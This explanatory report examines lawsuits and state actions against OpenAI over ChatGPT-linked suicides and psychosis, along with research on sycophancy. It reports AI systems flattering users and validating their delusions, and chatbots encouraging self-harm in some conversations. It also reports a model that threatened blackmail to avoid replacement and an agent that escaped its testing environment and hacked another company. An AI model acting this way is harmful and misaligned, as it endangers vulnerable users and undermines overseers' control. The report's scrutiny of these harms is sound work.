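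The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025) found the same sentence in the first paragraph of all seven complaints, saying that the tragedy was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design. Bergman said OpenAI had made a product "designed to blur the line between tool and companion" to gain engagement and market share, and had released it without the safeguards to protect the people it drew in. Jain called ChatGPT a product "designed by people to manipulate and distort reality", which attributes its behaviour to human choices, as a design-defect claim needs to do.

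All seven plaintiffs sued for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for unfair business practices. The four bereaved families added claims of wrongful death and negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute. The negligence per se claims may be hard to prove, because the suicide law requires deliberate encouragement, and a jury would have to find that intention in people at OpenAI rather than in the text their model produced.

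### Twelve cases before one judge

A week later the two groups asked for a coordinated proceeding covering their seven suits and the Raines'. According to their petition, the cases all involve GPT-4o, deaths and injuries from April 2025 onwards, and the same features, including memory, sycophancy, human mannerisms and constant availability. Coordination depends on common questions, so the lawyers had reason to emphasize the similarities, and they sometimes overstated them. The petition attributes all five deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", though the families' public accounts of Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey describe despair rather than delusion. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, rightly warned that the petition was a partisan document.

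OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Edelson PC had filed both suits. Delay was probably one reason for the opposition, since the Raines had sued more than two months before anyone else. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and paused every case until a coordination judge took over. He also cancelled a hearing set for later that month on OpenAI's separate motion for a pause, since the cases were already paused.

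His order lists 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13, perhaps because the lawyers had also put forward a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. Unlike a class action, coordination doesn't merge the claims, so each plaintiff must still prove what ChatGPT did to one person. The cases share pretrial preparation, which the two groups expected to include at least 20 depositions of company staff and terabytes of records. The Character.AI settlements ended those cases before a jury could see any such material, so this is the groups' best chance of finding out whether anyone at OpenAI chose engagement over safety.

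Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 it had grown to about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more. In August he approved a leadership team of four co-lead counsel, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned the lawyers that he would restructure the team if they didn't cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

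The law firms suing OpenAI don't all make the same argument. In April, Edelson PC (2026) filed seven suits in federal court over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI staff had identified the shooter as a credible threat months earlier and that the company's leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police. If that is true, OpenAI is at fault for not passing on what it knew, and a jury could find against it without accepting any theory about engagement.

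### The suits of 2026

Bergman's firm and Jain's organisation, by now called Tech Justice Law, filed another suit on June 11 with Susman Godfrey, a large trial firm. They sued OpenAI on behalf of Kristie Carrier, a Canadian whose 24-year-old daughter Alice had died the previous July. The suit adds a new claim, the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy. This claim applies Jain's view that rules that would bind a person should also apply to software, and it could matter if a court decides that product law is poorly suited to conversation. Carrier also wants the court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically and warn users of the dangers. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the version Alice used was no longer available, according to Kiprinform's *Canadian mother sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over daughter's death after ChatGPT conversations*.

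On the page for its suit *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, Tech Justice Law blames Alice's death on an "inadequately tested" product that "performed exactly as the company intended". These charges are in tension, because poor testing suggests that OpenAI didn't know what its model would do to someone like Alice, while the second phrase suggests that it did. A lawyer may plead both and let a jury choose, but an explanation of why she died needs to separate them.

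The suits brought in July made different claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and driven him towards a suicide attempt. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a complaint alleging that bad medical advice, mixed with spiritual guidance, led a pastor to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A chatbot's bad advice can injure people even if the chatbot wasn't designed to keep them talking.

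Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on October 14, in addition to the dozen earlier ones that Bernard and Hendrix counted. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Bergman's firm joined the suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In its press release, Tech Justice Law (2026) described him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and cited a police investigation that found no family or emotional cause, so OpenAI would struggle to reuse its main defence against the Raines. If Mathias was using a newer model than GPT-4o, OpenAI also couldn't argue that the product is no longer available.

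But his case fits the engagement argument poorly. ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into philosophical talk that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Elsewhere he spoke of "a few conversations" over three months, which is far less use than the ten or twelve hours a day that Jain has described in other cases. If a few conversations were enough to persuade him, what ChatGPT wrote was more dangerous than how long it kept him talking. The lawyers still say that OpenAI designed the platform to maximise engagement, but even if it did, that may have had little to do with his death.

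No jury has decided any of the cases against OpenAI. At the start of December 2026, no trial date had been reported in the coordinated proceeding, nor any ruling on whether the families' claims are sound. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a separate suit over the Connecticut killing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused on procedural grounds, because the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims.

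The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits and identifies the most important legal question now, which is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Judge Conway's contrary view in Garcia's case doesn't bind a California court. If Schulman agrees with OpenAI, the families will lose their strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness, but keep their negligence claims. Those may be enough, since the Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube was never asked whether their apps were defective products.

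## Deliberate design or loss of control: testing the explanation

The engagement explanation makes three claims: that companies' desire to keep people using their products shaped how chatbots behave, that this behaviour harms people, and that it caused particular deaths. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, mixed for the second and limited for the third.

### How users' ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic

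On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by the company's description, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text and examples of good replies, then trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

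OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called the decision "the wrong call".

Thumbs-up ratings don't measure how long people use a model, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI trained its model to prolong conversations. But OpenAI says it also measures "usage patterns" in these user trials. A version that people use more can therefore look better when the company decides what to release, much as in the feed tests at social-media companies.

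Experiments suggest why a company that follows its users' preferences would end up with a sycophantic chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of the paper's three experiments, which had 2,405 participants in total, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were readier to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, described a loop in which users give flattering replies good ratings and a company that trains on those ratings gets a more flattering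 model. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it.

OpenAI's account doesn't cover the case that made the issue famous, because Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update. His parents therefore need evidence about earlier versions of GPT-4o, whose training the post doesn't explain. The post also doesn't support the stronger charge of intent. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, a report on a suit brought in June 2026, called sycophancy "a designed feature of GPT-4o". In the OpenAI post that Florida relied on, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI thus admitted that it trained the model towards a bad target, but not that it wanted the model to flatter users.

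The objection that subscribers pay a flat fee is now somewhat weaker. OpenAI began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States in early 2026, so longer use can now bring in more money. ChatGPT had no advertisements when OpenAI made its 2024 design choices, though the prospect of advertising might have influenced them. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed documents on OpenAI's advertising practices, user engagement and retention. Those documents could show whether OpenAI's product teams had targets for use, which no published evidence has yet shown.

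### Does the behaviour harm people?

Cheng and her colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, so they can say what caused the small harm they found. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Their results give less support to the other half of the theory, that human-like design is to blame. In one experiment they also made the reply either warm and personal or neutral and machine-like, and the style made no significant difference to either outcome. In another, it made no significant difference whether they told participants that a person or an AI had written the reply. The second result weakens the case for laws like California's SB 243, which relies partly on telling users that they are talking to a machine.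 But these participants read only one reply about an imaginary quarrel, and a human-like manner might matter more over months, when people have had time to become attached.

Only one large randomised trial has looked at use over several weeks, and OpenAI helped to run it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a voice with a more emotionally engaging personality. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

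The researchers did not assign the amount of time people spent with the chatbot, so that result is weaker evidence that heavy use does damage than is often assumed. People who were already lonely may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The researchers did randomise who used text and who used the engaging voice. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for text, so the design did affect how long they stayed. Yet when the researchers compared people with equal amounts of use, the engaging-voice group was less dependent than the text group. This comparison may understate the harm, because it removes any dependence that came from the extra minutes. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, far less than the ten or twelve hours that Jain has described among people who contact her organisation.

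The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why averages are a poor guide here. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed almost no sign of emotional use on most measures, but a small number showed signs in more than half of their conversations. A product could be dangerous to these people even if it left the average user unharmed. The researchers couldn't tell whether growing emotional use came from the model or from events in the users' lives.

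These two papers may help the families most by showing what OpenAI knew. Its researchers were surveying users about emotional reliance by November 2024 and co-wrote a paper on dependence dated March 25, 2025, two and a half weeks before Adam died. In its May post on sycophancy, OpenAI conceded that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. For a negligence or failure-to-warn claim, this is better evidence than anything published so far about the company's motives.

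### Did it cause these deaths?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at what chatbots write to people in serious trouble. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used another AI model to label them. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average, which fits both the attachment theory and the simpler explanation that people in love write a lot.

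The researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. In 56% of cases the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. In about 10%, or roughly seven messages, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The researchers had recruited participants because something went wrong, so this rate can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. But the finding shows that the failures the families describe also occurred outside the cases that reached court.

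Many of the users in such accounts were already ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots harmed them or a relative. Four described a death by suicide. The paper counted previous mental illness in 32% of the reports, which is probably too low, because the form for people writing about someone else didn't ask about past diagnoses. The rate in those reports was 9%. Among people writing about themselves it was 55%, which is probably nearer the truth.

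The same reports also contain some evidence that the chatbots did more than attract people who were about to fall ill anyway. Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT a memory that carried across conversations. If the chatbots had only attracted such people, the cases should have followed the growth in users. However, Morrin and colleagues say that rising use could explain the pattern, and only 86 of the reports had dates.

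A previous illness doesn't defeat a lawsuit, but it makes the cause harder to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of them who die, researchers would have to compare suicidal people who use it with similar people who don't, and neither Moore's group nor Morrin's made that comparison.

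Chatbots might reduce the number of suicides. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved after using a therapy chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. Fang and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and even help to prevent suicide. The trial is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because it tested one built for therapy and compared it only with being on a waiting list. Still, campaigners should worry about this objection most, because a rule that made chatbots drop every conversation about suicide could also lead to deaths. The objection doesn't excuse the conduct that the Raines allege, since a chatbot can comfort a boy without discouraging him from telling his parents.

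### Harris's two statements at Davos

The claims so far don't depend on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The families don't need to prove anything about it. But Harris discusses chatbot-linked suicides and existential risk together.

In January 2026, Harris appeared in Davos during the World Economic Forum with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods who now works on preventing AI's dangers. The transcript is in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God*. Harris described Adam Raine's death and said that "not a single person" at the lab wanted the chatbot to behave that way. He argued that whatever makes a model uncontrollable when it talks to a young person also makes it uncontrollable when it writes millions of lines of code for infrastructure.

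A few minutes later he attributed chatbots' sycophancy to incentives, saying, "It's not sycophantic by accident." He said companies were in an arms race for engagement and market dominance, and that a chatbot that affirms people's beliefs creates a deeper and more dependent attachment than its rivals do.

These claims can both be true, although they sound contradictory. A company under competitive pressure chooses what to train for, such as users' approval. Training then produces behavior that wins approval but that nobody chose, including agreeing with a suicidal teenager. The company is responsible for the target even though the result surprises it. This fits well with OpenAI's account of the April update, in which the company decided to use the thumbs-up signal but did not decide that the model should validate delusions.

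The second statement still goes further than the evidence. Harris said sycophancy was meant to create dependence, but OpenAI's account supports only a claim about what caused it. He made the first remark about ChatGPT, and led into the second through Character.AI, where the evidence about motive is different. Both speakers also misremembered the Character.AI case. Each quoted the chatbot as inviting Sewell Setzer to join it on "the other side", but in Garcia's complaint it urges him to "come home". The real words are more ambiguous, and a jury would have had to decide what they meant to a 14-year-old.

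### The deaths as early misalignment

Bengio instead saw the sycophancy in the same cases as misalignment, a gap between what an AI system does and what its makers or users intend. He compared training an AI to writing a law, where companies find loopholes because legislators can't put everything they mean into words. Similarly, a model trained to please people will do so in ways its makers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the building of superhuman AI, also said of Adam Raine's death in 2025 that the chatbot's makers hadn't intended its behaviour. He expected the problem to become catastrophic in more intelligent systems.

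The deaths are decent evidence for the first half of that argument, since OpenAI set out to build a helpful assistant, trained it on an imperfect measure of helpfulness, and got something it hadn't wanted. But they are poor evidence for the second half, about losing human control. Bengio went on to discuss AI systems that resist being shut down, and an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model threatened an engineer with blackmail to avoid replacement. GPT-4o did nothing like that when OpenAI withdrew the April update, which took about a day. The step from a flattering chatbot to a loss of human control depends on the further premise that stronger models will pursue their own goals and resist correction. There is separate evidence for that premise, but the suicides add little to it.

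Carlton, Jain and Bergman instead blame the people who designed and sold the product, partly out of professional need. A lawyer suing a company has to show what the company did wrong, and arguing that the machine developed its own goals would come close to defending the company.

Loss of control isn't a very good defence. In a design-defect claim the families don't have to prove that anyone wanted the harm, so Harris's first statement does little to weaken their case. It could even help them argue failure to warn, because a company that can't predict what its product will write to a suicidal child ought to say so. The statement is a problem for the families when jurors ask whether a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI could argue that no safer version existed if nobody can control these models. The families can answer that OpenAI had a less sycophantic GPT-4o and went back to it. They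 can also argue that software outside the model can end a conversation regardless of what the model would write.

On a claim of intentional misconduct, California jurors can award punitive damages only if they find malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The head of an organisation that gave the Raines technical advice said "No one wanted this", which rules out the plainest kind of malice, an intention to injure. The families could still show conscious disregard, meaning that OpenAI's leaders knew the product was dangerous and released it anyway. For that, they need evidence that the leaders overruled internal warnings about vulnerable users. Testers' unease about the tone of an update released after Adam's death wouldn't be enough.

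### Change the product or stop the training

The gap between the two readings is clearer in the remedies. In May 2026, Jain and three colleagues at Tech Justice Law, with researchers at two universities, published a plan titled *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies, including tobacco, opioid-era and privacy cases, and concludes that damages alone rarely change how a company behaves. It recommends that courts ban the specific features that caused harm, set safer defaults for minors, limit data collection and appoint an independent monitor with the power to audit.

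One of their proposals, a "universal-holdout" experiment, would also help settle the factual dispute. A company would leave a random group of users on an unchanged version of its product and compare them with everyone else over time. This would show what a feature such as memory does to people, which the published studies mostly can't. But if the unchanged version has a feature that may be harming people, the company would knowingly be leaving some users with it.

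Liability bills take a broader approach. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue their developers. That would answer the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI is now disputing in the California cases. In Davos, Bengio suggested liability insurance as one way to change the companies' incentives, so the two camps agree on this point.

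They disagree about what should happen next. Banning endearments or adding a break reminder does nothing about a model that might escape its makers' control. Soares wants an international halt to the development of more capable AI. Bengio is trying to build a separate, honest AI that would check each output for danger before anyone sees it, and he admitted that this might take years. But a halt would leave today's chatbots unchanged and still in use by the same teenagers.

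### Eight states allege both

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI over both dangers. They filed separately in their own state courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its products were safe when they weren't. As evidence they cite ChatGPT's conversations about suicide, its sycophancy as a way of building dependency, and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

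In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment in July through a software flaw, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Attorney General's announcement, fifteen states asked OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The request would limit how a company develops AI, and it came from state officials who were about to sue over children's safety.

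Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes a sentence from Idaho's complaint that mentions both "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. Bergman, whose suits concern what ChatGPT wrote to its users, called the states' action the most significant of its kind against an AI company.

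The states can easily combine the two dangers in a consumer-protection suit because they need to show only that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Combining them doesn't show that they have the same cause. Neither users' thumbs-up ratings nor a wish to keep people chatting can explain the hacking of Hugging Face. In both cases, the states allege that OpenAI put profit ahead of adequate safety testing. This accusation is simpler than engagement-driven design and would still stand if the engagement theory failed. Iowa has gone furthest in separating the two dangers, with a count specifically about how OpenAI tests its agents.
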